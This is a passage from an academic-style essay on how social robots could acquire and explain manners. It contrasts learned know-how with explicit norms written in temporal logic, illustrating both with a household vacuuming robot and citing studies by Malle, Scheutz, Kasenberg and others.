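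Dreyfus also has little to say about other people. Aristotle thought people acquire practical wisdom mainly by spending time with good people and doing as they do. Dreyfus mentions apprenticeship but doesn't explain how it works. Varela thinks people become ethical experts simply by participating fully in their community, but Gallagher finds Varela's treatment of social life underdeveloped.

Varela replaces Dreyfus's mindless flow with a mindful kind of skill, which he finds in the Confucian thinker Mencius. Mindful people pay attention to the situation and to their own inclinations, extend what they know from one case to another by analogy, and stay alert instead of reacting automatically. Varela still shares Dreyfus's suspicion of reasoned deliberation, although he accepts that every society needs rules and that wise people adapt them to the particular case. Gallagher replies that making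 those rules takes deliberation and discussion, and that deliberating well is itself a skill, since it involves knowing how, when and with whom to do it. With this correction, the know-how view can include rules and reasons as things that skilled people make, use and sometimes set aside.

Another objection to the comparison with driving and chess is that learners of both start with explicit rules, but children do not learn kindness that way. Long before they can follow a rule, children respond to faces and tones of voice, and the adults around them shape what they notice and enjoy. When a parent later tells a child to be generous, the child can obey only because they already have some sense of what generosity looks like. Some unreflective manners are therefore rules that have become habits, while others come from an earlier sensitivity that never took the form of rules.

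Robots differ in a similar way. Engineers wrote norms for overtaking into the reward of the navigation system SA-CADRL, so it resembles the learner driver, and it makes sense to ask which rule its overtaking came from. A network trained on people's ratings of living-room scenes is closer to the child, though it learns from far less information. Nobody gave it a rule about vacuuming near people, so there is no original rule to recover.

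### Robots that learn right and wrong from experience

Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) applied a similar idea to robotics in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*. They object to built-in rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because a robot could obey them only if it understood them fully, reasoned perfectly and always perceived its surroundings accurately. They want robots to learn right and wrong from their own experience instead. They illustrate the seven competences in their design with a scene in which the robot watches one agent hit another, who cries out in pain.

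The robot first needs values of its own. Balkenius and colleagues would give it a simulated physiology, with artificial hormones and internal variables to keep in balance, so that events can be good or bad for the robot itself. The second competence is development, in which the robot forms its moral values by dealing with people over time, as a child does but faster. Two robots with different upbringings should therefore behave differently.

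The third is social emotion, for which they offer some simple mathematics. An emotional state $E$ consists of amounts of hope, fear, relief and frustration, and its overall value is

$$V(E) = \text{hope} - \text{fear} + \text{relief} - \text{frustration}$$

Pride is the hope of a social reward such as praise, and shame is the fear of a social punishment such as contempt. After an event, the value of the next state is the difference between what happened, $E_t$, and what the robot expected, $E'_t$:

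$$V(E_{t+1}) = V(E_t) - V(E'_t)$$

Suppose the robot expects praise worth 0.8 and gets praise worth 0.3. Its next state has a value of −0.5, which is a kind of frustration. If it expects a scolding worth −0.8 and nobody says anything, the value is +0.8, which is relief. The formula does not account for embarrassment, however. The researchers write that more praise than expected can turn into embarrassment, which they count as a negative emotion, but the formula gives surplus praise a positive value.

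The fourth competence lets the robot learn by watching. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the robot stores a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$. When it sees someone hit another person and the victim cries out, it lowers the value of hitting, as it would if it had struck the blow itself. It may also come to expect the attacker to hit again. It might lower its opinion of the victim for being hit, or raise it to compensate. Balkenius and colleagues say that both happen.

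The robot needs the fifth competence, perceiving causes, to blame the right agent. Balkenius and colleagues cite an experiment in which people compared the severity of harmful actions in simple scenes. A model that used only physical factors, such as force and distance travelled, predicted 80% of their choices.

For the sixth, the robot remembers which actions lead to which outcomes, as a set of pairs $\langle a_i, o_i \rangle$. It can search this memory backwards, starting from an outcome it wants (the hitting stops) and finding an action likely to produce it. The seventh is understanding what others are trying to do. The robot uses a model

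$$B = G(s, \varphi)$$

in which $B$ is someone's behaviour, $s$ is the observable situation and $\varphi$ stands for hidden factors, including the person's goal. The robot sees the behaviour and works out which goal would have produced it. If someone keeps moving towards an object, they probably want it, so passing it to them would help and standing in the way would hinder.

The last two competences make this design easier to explain than the learned policies in the earlier examples. A robot that stepped between the two agents would have a stored link between stepping in and the hitting stopping, which an engineer could look up. So even a design that rejects built-in moral rules can include something close to a readable reason.

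Balkenius and colleagues outline a design but do not report a robot that has all seven competences. They also acknowledge that hitting is an easy case because the harm is obvious. It would be much harder for a robot to learn that flying a flag upside down is a terrible thing to do in some communities, since that depends on what the flag means to people. Their robot has no language, so nobody can explain this to it. Since it learns from the people around it, its morality depends on where it "spends its formative years".

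They argue, too confidently, that a robot that has learned moral behaviour from experience will be able to recognise the same situations again, unlike a robot whose rules are not connected to its senses. But a robot can learn to tie the right response to the wrong feature of a situation. For example, a robot that relied on the living-room network, which cannot tell whether anyone is talking, might hold back when four people are asleep on the sofas but interrupt a conversation on the far side of the room.

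*From social interaction to ethical AI*, a talk on the research roadmap of Rolf, Crook and Steil, sets a more modest aim. It proposes that machines learn what people find socially acceptable, which requires them to be receptive to feedback. Much of the debate about machine ethics has instead concentrated on dilemmas that people themselves cannot agree on. The talk also points out that because such a machine changes after delivery, designers cannot vet it as they would an ordinary product. The proposal has the same weakness that Gallagher found in Dreyfus, since what people accept may not be good. If a family laughs whenever their robot startles the grandmother, and the robot learns from their reactions, it will probably do it again.

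### Skill that people and robots form together

Balkenius and colleagues put the moral skill inside the robot, whereas Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, look for it in the interaction. Damiano and Dumouchel think that people treat robots as social partners because this helps them coordinate with something whose behaviour they cannot fully control. Treating a robot this way need not involve any false belief. Similarly, a friend who lends you a jigsaw and warns you that it is "a bit temperamental" is telling you to handle it with care, and does not believe that the saw has moods.

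Damiano and Dumouchel take a similar view of emotion. Some social robots work through an "affective loop", in which the robot's expression affects the person emotionally, the person reacts, and the robot responds to the reaction. The robot's expressions are meant to influence the person and keep the two coordinated, not to report feelings the robot already has. In *Emotions in Relation* (2020), Damiano and Dumouchel therefore set aside whether robots can have emotions and argue instead that robots can coordinate emotionally with people.

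The sociologist Sherry Turkle regards such robots as a form of cheating because they seem to offer care that they cannot give. Damiano and Dumouchel reply that this blanket condemnation misses moral differences between robots, since it applies equally to one that helps autistic children practise social skills and to a sex robot that lets its user act out a rape. They propose "synthetic ethics", in which researchers place people and robots in experimental situations, examine the ethics of the behaviour that develops, and use what they learn to improve the robots. Researchers then address ethical questions during design and testing instead of settling them in advance with a fixed list of rules.

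Synthetic ethics makes robots less transparent. Suppose that a robot hangs its head when its owner scolds it. If the purpose of the gesture is to soften the owner's mood, it is not evidence that the robot has learned anything from the scolding, though most owners would take it that way. Owners need to know what the robot's expressions are for, and they cannot learn this from the expressions alone.

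Rajaonah and Zio (2022), in *Social Robotics and Synthetic Ethics*, combine Varela's ethical know-how, synthetic ethics and a model of intrinsically moral robots in a plan to study how elderly people interact with social robots. Researchers would observe the interactions without taking part, hold focus groups and hand out questionnaires to find out how such interactions could produce ethical expertise in both the people and the robots. The plan has no results yet, so it provides no evidence that people and robots can form ethical expertise together. Its methods are also better suited to studying the people than the robots, because an elderly woman can tell a focus group how she has changed, but researchers would have to test a robot before and after the interactions to find out what it had learned.

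### What transparency would require

Parents hiring a nanny usually ask about previous jobs and observe what the nanny notices, does on good and bad days, and makes of criticism, rather than asking for a rulebook. If a robot's manners are also a skill, its owners and auditors need much the same information about it.

They would need to know how the robot's behaviour was formed, including whose demonstrations or ratings it learned from, how the simulated people in its training behaved, and what each household has corrected since. Someone has to record this at the time, because robots with different histories can end up with identical weights, as two of the toy robots did. Such robots also behave identically, so someone who fully understood the network could predict its behaviour equally well without the history. The history is useful because nobody understands networks of realistic size that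 well, and because it shows who taught the robot its habits.

Which cues the robot responds to is a separate question, which a tester can investigate by changing one thing at a time. For example, the same four guests could sit in the same places, first talking and then silent. If the robot behaves the same way both times, it is not responding to the conversation, even if it seems considerate.

Behaving politely on one evening is weak evidence of social skill, so the robot also has to behave well in varied cases. These should include exceptions to the rule against vacuuming when people are at home, such as when a host wants the floor clean before dinner or the guests are at the far end of a large room. Varela and Gallagher both think that wisdom shows in recognising when a rule does not fit, and without these exceptions a robot that never vacuums when anyone is at home would pass every test.

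Finally, a considerate person who is corrected with "not while the music is on" will stop for the music and carry on when it ends. The toy robot treated the people and the music as equally responsible for the correction. To notice this, a tester has to correct the robot once and then test it in similar situations as well as the one that prompted the correction.

This approach doesn't require the robot to speak, so it suits a wordless companion such as the Familiar. But it would take far more trials than most families have the patience for, so manufacturers or auditors would have to run them. It also explains tendencies better than single events. Knowing that the robot usually keeps its distance from groups helps an owner to live with it, but an investigator who wants to know why it drove into somebody's foot needs the cause of that particular movement.

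### Whether people could meet the same standard

People cannot fully explain their own social skill, and some philosophers conclude that it is unfair to expect more of machines. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) makes this argument about software that helps to decide matters such as bail and loans. It quotes a researcher who says that lenders' decisions depend heavily on the first few seconds and on how much they like the applicant, so a well-groomed young person does better than an unshaven one. Lenders can still give reasons afterwards, but those reasons may not describe how they reached the decision. The paper adds that nobody demands a description of a judge's brain processes.

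Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways to explain behaviour. The physical stance uses physics and chemistry, the design stance uses the way the parts work together, and the intentional stance uses beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, the intentional stance explains her decision well, while an account of her neurons would not help her friends understand it. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and they expect only the main reasons. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of algorithms should generally take this form too. They worry that stricter demands will keep useful systems out of the fields where they could do most good. In 2018, for example, a committee of the UK House of Lords wanted to delay the use of neural networks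 for some purposes until their decisions could be explained thoroughly.

For the vacuuming robot, an explanation of this kind might be "It waited because it thought you were talking and did not want to interrupt." The host can understand this in a second and also check it. If the explanation is right, the robot should start when the guests fall silent and wait again when they start talking again. Dennett's own test for attributing beliefs to a system is whether they help predict what it does. An explanation that fails this test does not meet even the standard that Zerilli and colleagues recommend.

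Critics reply that some failures can be explained only by a system's design. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people, its automatic stability system had repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor gave the wrong angle. The system relied on a single sensor, which is what the engineers had to change. Saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it is true as far as it goes, but leaves this out. The same critics argue that because engineers can inspect and redesign an algorithm much more easily than anyone can rewire a brain, they are more responsible for what it does and should make it more transparent where they reasonably can. Some networks may also respond to combinations of inputs that match no human concept, which would leave no belief to attribute to them.

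Another reply is that an organisation that automates decisions affecting people's rights, opportunities or wellbeing owes them reasons they could accept as citizens, even though human self-knowledge is limited. This argument is stronger for a care home whose robot decides whose call to answer first than for a family whose robot vacuums at the wrong moment. Opponents answer that rigorous performance testing can satisfy the public without a full explanation, at least for lower-risk medical systems.

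The critics have a further point about social behaviour. According to *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, people can often explain someone's decision from shared norms even if that person cannot. When a guest stops talking as the host begins a toast, for example, the other guests know why. Observers will explain a robot's behaviour in the same way, but the norm may have nothing to do with what caused it. If a robot steers around two people who are talking, observers may think it is respecting their conversation when it is only keeping its distance from bodies.

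Giving a reason also influences how people behave afterwards, which may not be true of robots. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* rejects the claim that people and AI systems are equally opaque. Someone who says "I waited because you were talking" tends to act on that reason in future, partly because others will notice if they don't. The reason therefore helps to predict what they will do, even if it was not quite accurate when they gave it. A robot's separate language model can produce the same sentence without affecting the controller that drives the wheels.

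Defenders of opaque systems often point to their performance. One research team concluded that higher standards for "inscrutable yet more accurate algorithms" could harm social welfare, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, which calls "yet more accurate" an important qualifier. That condition is hard to meet for manners, because the people who rated the living-room scenes agreed only loosely about when a robot should vacuum. A lender can check an algorithm's predictions against loan repayments, but a household has no such record of what would have been polite.

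Zerilli and colleagues are probably right about the host, who needs a short explanation and would ignore a technical one. Their argument is much weaker for the auditor, who has to check whether the short explanation is true.

### Whether a robot can have practical wisdom at all

The know-how view can make learned policies look better than they are. Neither people's social skill nor a trained network consists of stated rules, but this does not show that the network has social skill, because bad manners do not consist of stated rules either.

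Sullins, in *Artificial Phronesis and the Social Robot*, argues that the important situations in a person's life come only once, so past experience never fully determines the right response. A social robot has only its programming and what it has learned from data. If practical wisdom is a real ability that nobody can program and no machine can learn from past experience alone, then robots will never have meaningful relations with people. Sullins leaves the question open and looks to Dewey for an account of practical wisdom as a natural capacity that other kinds of agent might also have.

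In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons argue that it is not. They grant for the sake of argument that machine learning could reproduce good habits, because habits are regular and a system can learn regularities from examples. But they argue that such a machine would have the morality of a "nice teenager". It would mean well and behave well in familiar situations, but it would not know what to do when good principles conflict.

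Groff and Symons give the example of a man who has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day and then gets a chance to hear his favourite band, which means staying away overnight. An adult may see that breaking the promise would be forgivable, while a teenager might bang the table and insist that a promise is a promise. Engineers could train a machine on examples of keeping promises and on examples of pursuing what matters in life. Groff and Symons ask what would then determine which set it follows. A third set of examples could settle this, but the machine might then have to weigh that set against something else. This is close to Ryle's regress, with training sets in place of rules.

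The regress is a problem for a machine that stores its principles separately and needs another principle to choose between them. It is less clearly a problem for a network that learns from whole situations in which people have already balanced the considerations. Like a person, such a network does not use a rule to weigh them. Groff and Symons also define practical wisdom as a power that no one can turn into a program, so no behaviour by a machine, however wise it seemed, could count against their conclusion. Their main technical example, the chatbot Sparrow, learned to follow 19 rules in 2022 and could not decide between them when they conflicted. Current language models will readily weigh a promise against a concert and reach a sensible verdict, although this does not show that a robot would act on it.

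A family would probably be satisfied with a vacuuming robot that had the manners of a nice teenager, because vacuuming rarely requires wisdom. Care work does require it. If an elderly man falls, gets up unhurt and asks the robot not to tell his daughter, the robot has to weigh his privacy against his safety. Groff and Symons would hesitate to leave such a decision even to a person with only a teenager's judgement.

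## The view that a robot should hold its norms in explicit form

If the care robot tells the daughter about her father's fall, her father will probably want to know why it ignored his request. If the robot runs on a trained network, the only answer may be that telling her scored higher than keeping quiet. The psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz think a robot that looks after people should be able to give a better answer, so they want it to have explicit norms, stored in a form that it can look up, reason with and state.

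In *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, Malle and Scheutz (2014) started from what makes people morally competent and asked how engineers could build the same abilities into robots. Their account in *Learning How to Behave* has five elements. The robot must possess norms and a moral vocabulary, and it must carry out moral judgement, action and communication. It needs norms for all three activities, and it needs the vocabulary mainly for communication, which includes objecting when others break a norm and justifying or apologising for its own violations.

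Malle and Scheutz think engineers cannot program the whole network of human norms in advance, so robots have to learn the norms and keep them up to date. They agree with the defenders of know-how on this, but disagree with them about what the learning should produce.

Supporters of explicit norms object to learning behaviour alone mainly because behaviour does not show which actions are obligatory. Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, point out that if a robot never sees anyone do something, it cannot tell whether the action is forbidden or merely ineffective. Suppose no family in the training data vacuums at midnight, which may be out of consideration for the neighbours or because everyone is asleep. A robot that copies them will be quiet at midnight, but it has no basis for deciding whether to vacuum when the neighbours are on holiday and its owner has just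 spilled flour. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, add that a robot without explicit norms cannot represent a conflict between norms, only a choice of action. A robot with explicit norms can cite them to justify what it did, which Scheutz and Little call being explainable "in a strong sense".

### A household norm in temporal logic

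Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, gave explicit norms to a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot. One of them is not to talk to people while they are speaking. They wrote it in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

$$\forall h.\ \mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{human}(h) \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{talk}(r)\ \mathbf{U}\ \neg\,\text{talking}(h))\big)$$

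| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∀h | for everything h in the robot's world |
| **G** | now and at every later time step |
| → | if the left side is true, so is the right |
| ¬ | not |
| **U** | the left side stays true until the right side becomes true |

The letter *r* stands for the robot. The formula means that at every moment, and for every human, the robot does not talk until that human is not talking. If the human is already silent, the condition after **U** is true and the robot may speak. Two more operators, **F** ("at some future time") and **X** ("at the next time step"), cover norms such as eventually putting the vacuum cleaner away.

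The formula has a small flaw. In the standard reading of **U**, the right side must eventually become true, so if a guest never stopped talking, the robot would break the norm even if it stayed quiet the whole time. An engineer can find this mistake by reading one line and correct it without changing anything else, which nobody could do with the 50,000 numbers in the living-room network.

### Weighing one violation against another

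Norms often conflict, so a robot that had to satisfy all of them would sometimes have no acceptable plan. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore give each norm a weight.

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

Software converts each norm into an automaton, a diagram of states that tracks whether the norm is being satisfied. At every time step the planner picks an action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep it or suspend it. The automaton of a suspended norm stays where it was, as if that moment had not happened, and the plan incurs a cost equal to the norm's weight. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest expected total:

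$$\text{cost} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \times (\text{sum of the weights suspended at step } t), \qquad \gamma = 0.99$$

Because $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1, later violations count slightly less than earlier ones.

In one test there is broken glass on the floor, and a person in the next room has a 12.5% chance of walking in at each step. Ignoring the glass for one step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuuming it up damages the robot, but the penalty for that is only 200, so the robot vacuums it up. In another test the robot can warn the person instead, but the person is on the phone and has an 80% chance of still talking when the robot arrives. Interrupting the call has an expected penalty of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, and leaving the glass there forever adds 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never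 cleans up the glass.

Every term in this calculation has a name, which is a great improvement on a network. But the decision also depends on $\gamma$, which is not a norm. If $\gamma$ were 0.995, leaving the glass for ever would count for 200, the total would be 203.98, and the robot would vacuum it up after all. Kasenberg and Scheutz themselves say it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

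The weights also imply trade-offs that few owners would think to check. With these four weights, a chance of injury above 1 in 8,000 justifies talking over somebody, which seems reasonable, but so does getting a room clean six time steps sooner, which seems rude. Strict priorities would avoid the second result, because no amount of a lesser norm could outweigh a greater one, but then the slightest risk of injury would justify any interruption. Someone would have to decide in advance how much the fallen man's privacy matters relative to his safety. The robot could then state the number, though the man might reasonably dispute it.

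Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge a practical limit as well. Their method soon becomes unworkable for sets of even moderate size, because each norm can be kept or suspended at each step. Four norms give 16 combinations, and twenty give more than a million.

### Answering a "why" question

The same comparison of costs can produce a justification. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) imagined a robot shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one. One rule requires it to leave the shop with both items, but a higher-priority rule forbids it to leave with anything it has not bought. It therefore buys the glasses and leaves without the watch.

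When the owner asks why something happened, the program first checks that it did happen. If the owner asks why the robot bought nothing, for example, the robot replies that it bought the glasses. Next the program checks whether things could have gone differently. If they could not, the robot says so, as when the owner asks why it did not buy both items. If they could, the program constructs an alternative in which the event does not happen and compares the rules that each course of action breaks. When asked why it did not leave with both items, the robot replies that it could have, but that this would have broken more important rules. If the owner presses further, the robot describes the alternative (pick up both, buy the watch, walk out) and explains that leaving with unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch.

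When asked why it bought the glasses in particular, the robot replies that it could have bought the watch instead without breaking more important rules, whereas people in the same position often invent a reason.

Such an answer both justifies the action by a norm and explains it, because the planner used the same ranking of norms to choose the action. The robot does not need a separate program to infer its reasons. However, the example assumes that the outcome of every action is certain. In a real home, a robot might plan well and still get a bad result through bad luck, and Kasenberg and colleagues leave open how it should explain that.

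The researchers tested the answers on people recruited online, 89 of whom gave usable data. Each person read five written conversations with the robot and rated three statements on a five-point scale. The robot's answers came in three versions. The first was the program's full output. The second gave the same content but read the formulas out almost literally ("For every thing, always not leave the store and…"). In the third, which they wrote by hand, the robot said only that the alternative would have broken more important rules, without saying which.

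People reported understanding what the robot meant and how it made decisions significantly better with the full answers than with the literal or vague ones. The version of the answer accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings for understanding what the robot meant, 28% for understanding how it made decisions, and 12% for trust in its ability to obey norms in a principled way. Trust was significantly higher with the full answers than with the literal ones (p = 0.004), but the difference between the full and vague answers fell just short of significance (p = 0.060). People rated their own understanding and were not asked to predict what the robot would do in another shop.

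A more recent program shows that readable rules do not guarantee a true explanation. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) applies the method to a hospital rota with twenty written policies, most of them nurses' preferences. The penalty is 3 points for breaking a preference, and 5 points plus the number of missing nurses for understaffing a shift. If a user asks why a nurse called Howard did not get a certain day shift, the program gives him the shift, draws up the rota again and reports which policies the new rota breaks.

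In Howard's case there were too many possible rotas to check, so the program stopped after five seconds and used the latest one it had found, which broke another nurse's preference. Its explanation to the user was that "all possible schedules would violate policies", which it had not established. A note underneath said that other schedules might violate different policies, but not that one might violate none. The 12 people who read the explanation could not have found the error from the text. Of these, 9 said that it made sense and the other 3 said that it did after a second reading.

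### Changing the norms in conversation

In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), users can also change the shopping robot's norms by talking to it. "You must" or "you mustn't" adds a norm, and "you don't have to" or "you may" removes one. If the robot has already left the shop when the user forbids leaving, it adds the norm and will then list that norm among those it broke. A sentence that begins with "suppose" changes the norms only hypothetically, so the user can ask what the robot would have done under the changed norms. Saying "make it so" puts the change into effect.

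Deleting an explicit norm is a much cleaner way to take back a lesson than was possible with the toy robot. The other norms stay as they were, and the planner works out the new behaviour from them. An owner can also see the effect of a change before making it, which is not possible when correcting a network by repeatedly saying "not now".

Users must specify exactly which norm they want the system to remove. The system gives a new norm priority over older ones, so someone who repeated the instruction to leave with everything would presumably place it above the ban on stealing. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest accepting removals only from trusted users and perhaps making some moral norms permanent. Somebody would still have to decide who counts as trusted in a home with children and visitors.

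### Learning norms that people can read

So far the engineers or the user have supplied the norms. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, admit that there is no solid model of how people represent, activate and learn norms, so robot designers have nothing ready-made to copy. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, begin by asking the community. They define a norm as a list of five things:

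$$N = \langle S, C, A, D_f, P \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the community, $C$ is the context, $A$ is the action, and $P$ is how widely people comply. $D_f$ is how strongly people demand the action of one another or forbid it, from −1 for the strictest prohibition to +1 for the strictest duty. This demand distinguishes a norm from a habit such as putting milk in coffee, which many people do but don't require of each other. By this definition, much of what a household robot has to learn is one family's taste rather than a norm.

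To collect norms, Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library or a beach, and gave them a minute per picture to type what one is supposed to do there, or what one is not allowed to do. The answers depended heavily on the scene. Of the 80 most common duties (ten for each of eight scenes), 70 appeared for only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 most common prohibitions. This is encouraging because the robot's planner may need to process only the few norms that apply to the current scene.

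In a second study, 100 people judged whether given norms applied to a scene. They recognised duties quickly and almost unanimously, but were slower and less reliable with prohibitions. Prohibitions are also hard for a robot to learn by watching, because when people obey them there is no behaviour to observe. This is a problem for a vacuuming robot, because the social norms it should follow are mostly prohibitions.

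The norms that people supply are only a starting set. The robot then plays what Malle and colleagues call a Norm Learning Game, in text or virtual reality, where its mistakes hurt nobody. It receives a context and a task and proposes a plan, which people correct. The correction may concern the context ("No, we aren't in the patient room"), a missing norm or the strength of a norm, and the robot changes only that part. The toy robot could not make these distinctions. As of 2020, the method had not yet been fully tested.

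People also contradict one another, and Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, give every norm an interval that records how well the evidence supports it. Their example is a library. The duty to be quiet has the interval [0.9, 1], which means strong evidence that it applies. The ban on talking has [0.3, 0.6], which means weak evidence either way. With each new piece of evidence, both ends of the interval move by the rule

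$$\text{new} = p_1 \times \text{old} + p_2 \times \text{evidence}, \qquad p_1 + p_2 = 1$$

Suppose $p_1 = 0.8$ and $p_2 = 0.2$ and, for simplicity, that each person's answer counts as [1, 1] for yes and [0, 0] for no. A robot with no information about whether talking is permitted starts at [0, 1]. One person says yes, which gives [0.2, 1], and the next says no, which gives [0.16, 0.8]. The interval has narrowed because the robot has more evidence, but it is still wide because the evidence is limited and conflicting. If the same two people answer in the opposite order, the result is [0.2, 0.84], so order affects explicit norms too. But each interval has a label, so an owner can see which norm is in doubt and tell the robot in a sentence whether it holds.

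A robot may also have to work out its norms from what people do. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) search for a formula that fits observed behaviour, so that engineers can read it and apply it to new problems. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) identifies the very large number of possible formulas as a key challenge.

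Weights are hard to recover as well. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) had a program watch an agent on a grid of nine squares that wanted to reach a good square and avoid a bad one. When the agent gave the two norms equal weight, the program inferred weights of 0.668 and 0.332, yet it still copied the agent's behaviour exactly. A robot that used these weights to explain its priorities would wrongly report that one norm mattered twice as much as the other to the agent it had learned from.

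Scheutz and Little use a simpler method in a simulated supermarket. If the robot has seen only one action at a position, it treats that action as obligatory. If it has seen several, it treats them all as permitted. It treats any action it hasn't seen there as forbidden. From 1,000 demonstrations of fetching a basket, the robot derived an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 usable positions. This left so few choices that it could fetch the basket almost every time from the start without breaking any norms, while an ordinary learner needed about 1,500 rounds of practice. From two complete shopping trips, a second program inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put food in it, pay and leave.

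This is an impressive way to learn quickly and safely, but a much less impressive source of reasons. Most of the 278 "obligations" just describe the route to the baskets. If someone asked the robot why it turned left at the cheese, it would reply that it had to. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that what looks like a duty may only be the best action. Arnold and Scheutz criticise robots that learn only behaviour for the same confusion, and writing the result in logic does not remove it.

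### Exceptions that nobody stated

Defenders of know-how will object that no list of norms is complete, because people rarely state the exceptions. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, complains that a voice assistant lacks the norm against announcing the weather to someone who is asleep. An engineer can quickly add that rule, but another will always be missing. The language that Merhout and Inclezan use has rules that "normally" apply and lets engineers state which rule takes priority in a conflict, but the engineers still have to anticipate the conflict.

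Arnold and Scheutz take this objection seriously and treat it as a problem about the "spirit" of a norm, the unstated purposes and limits that competent people take for granted. They describe a moderator who asks a man to stop interrupting so that somebody else can finish. When the moderator later invites him to speak, he shakes his head with his lips pressed shut. He has obeyed the request literally, but people will think he is being childish. In Pittsburgh, a delivery robot stopped at the edge of a crossing and blocked a person in a wheelchair. It was right to wait at the crossing, but not in the only place where a wheelchair could get onto the pavement.

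Arnold and Scheutz argue that more detailed rules won't solve this, because the situations to which a norm applies may have no single feature in common. People ask for directions in car parks, hotel lobbies and text messages. The norm is roughly that someone who knows the way should tell them, but not if a stranger wants a friend's home address, if the person asking is a robber on the run, or if the play has started. Arnold and Scheutz write the norm as a formula with an extra condition that the situation is normal. They propose that a robot learn four things: which situations count as a given context, which norms apply there, which of these to follow when they conflict, and which permitted action best achieves its goal. They say engineers know how to do only the last.

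That formula depends heavily on the word "normal". Someone has to judge whether a situation is normal, and if a further rule made that judgement, Ryle's regress would begin again. Arnold and Scheutz are more persuasive about what happens after a mistake. A shop manager can tell a cleaning robot, "Clean another aisle, this one is not safe." A robot with a concept of an unsafe floor can act on this at once, while one that has learned only from rewards might have to mop several spills first. So explicit norms may be most useful as something people and robots can correct together, even if the norms never capture the whole skill.

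### Whether the robot can tell that a norm applies

The simulated vacuum cleaner receives a correct list of what is true at every moment, including whether anyone is talking. A real robot usually needs a neural network to produce such a list from its microphone and camera signals. If the network misses a quiet conversation, the planner will follow the norm perfectly according to its list, but the robot will vacuum while the guests are talking and, if asked why, will give the false explanation that nobody was talking.

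An auditor would still be better off than with a single large network. The log would show that the robot had the norm, that the planner applied it, and that the entry for "talking" was false at the time, so the fault lay in the robot's hearing rather than its norms. But the log helps only with failures that correspond to a named entry. Malle and colleagues propose using a neural network to recognise the context from photographs or video, and the context determines which norms the robot considers. If the network mistakes a wake for a party, the robot may cite real norms that are all irrelevant.

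The planner also doesn't control some of the robot's manners. The simulated robot chooses between actions such as moving north, vacuuming and warning someone. A lower-level controller, which may itself be a learned policy, usually determines how fast a robot approaches, how near it passes and how loudly it speaks.

### Adding a language model

A language model could supply some of what the formulas lack by translating ordinary sentences into temporal logic. *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (2024) cites two tools that already do this, Lang2LTL for commands to robots and Cook2LTL for recipes. With such a tool, an owner could give instructions in their own words instead of the fixed phrases that the shopping robot requires.

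Translation can go wrong in ways that matter. "Don't vacuum until the guests have gone" could become either of these:

$$\neg\,\text{vacuum}\ \mathbf{U}\ \neg\,\text{guests} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{G}\,(\text{guests} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{vacuum})$$

Under the formula on the left, the instruction expires once the guests leave, so the robot may vacuum while next week's visitors are there. Under the formula on the right, the instruction also applies to every future guest. The owner may have meant either. Because the model outputs a formula, the robot can ask which one the owner meant before it acts, and an auditor can later check which one it stored.

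It is riskier to let the model judge exceptions while the robot is working. In 2023 Arnold and Scheutz doubted that training a language model on people's preferences could capture the spirit of a request such as "wait for your turn". Current models handle many such requests sensibly in text, so their doubt now looks too strong. Judging a real room from an image may be harder, as the scores of the untrained image-and-text model in *Mind the Context* suggest.

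Researchers working on explicit norms have recently been cautious about using foundation models. Merhout and Inclezan's program builds its sentences from fixed templates. Scheutz and Little mention a foundation model only as a possible future aid, which a robot might consult in places where no demonstrator has been. If a robot asked one whether tonight's party was an exception to the rule against vacuuming, it could still state the rule exactly, but any reason for setting the rule aside would come from a model with billions of unlabelled numbers.

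## The view that technical tools can explain a learned policy

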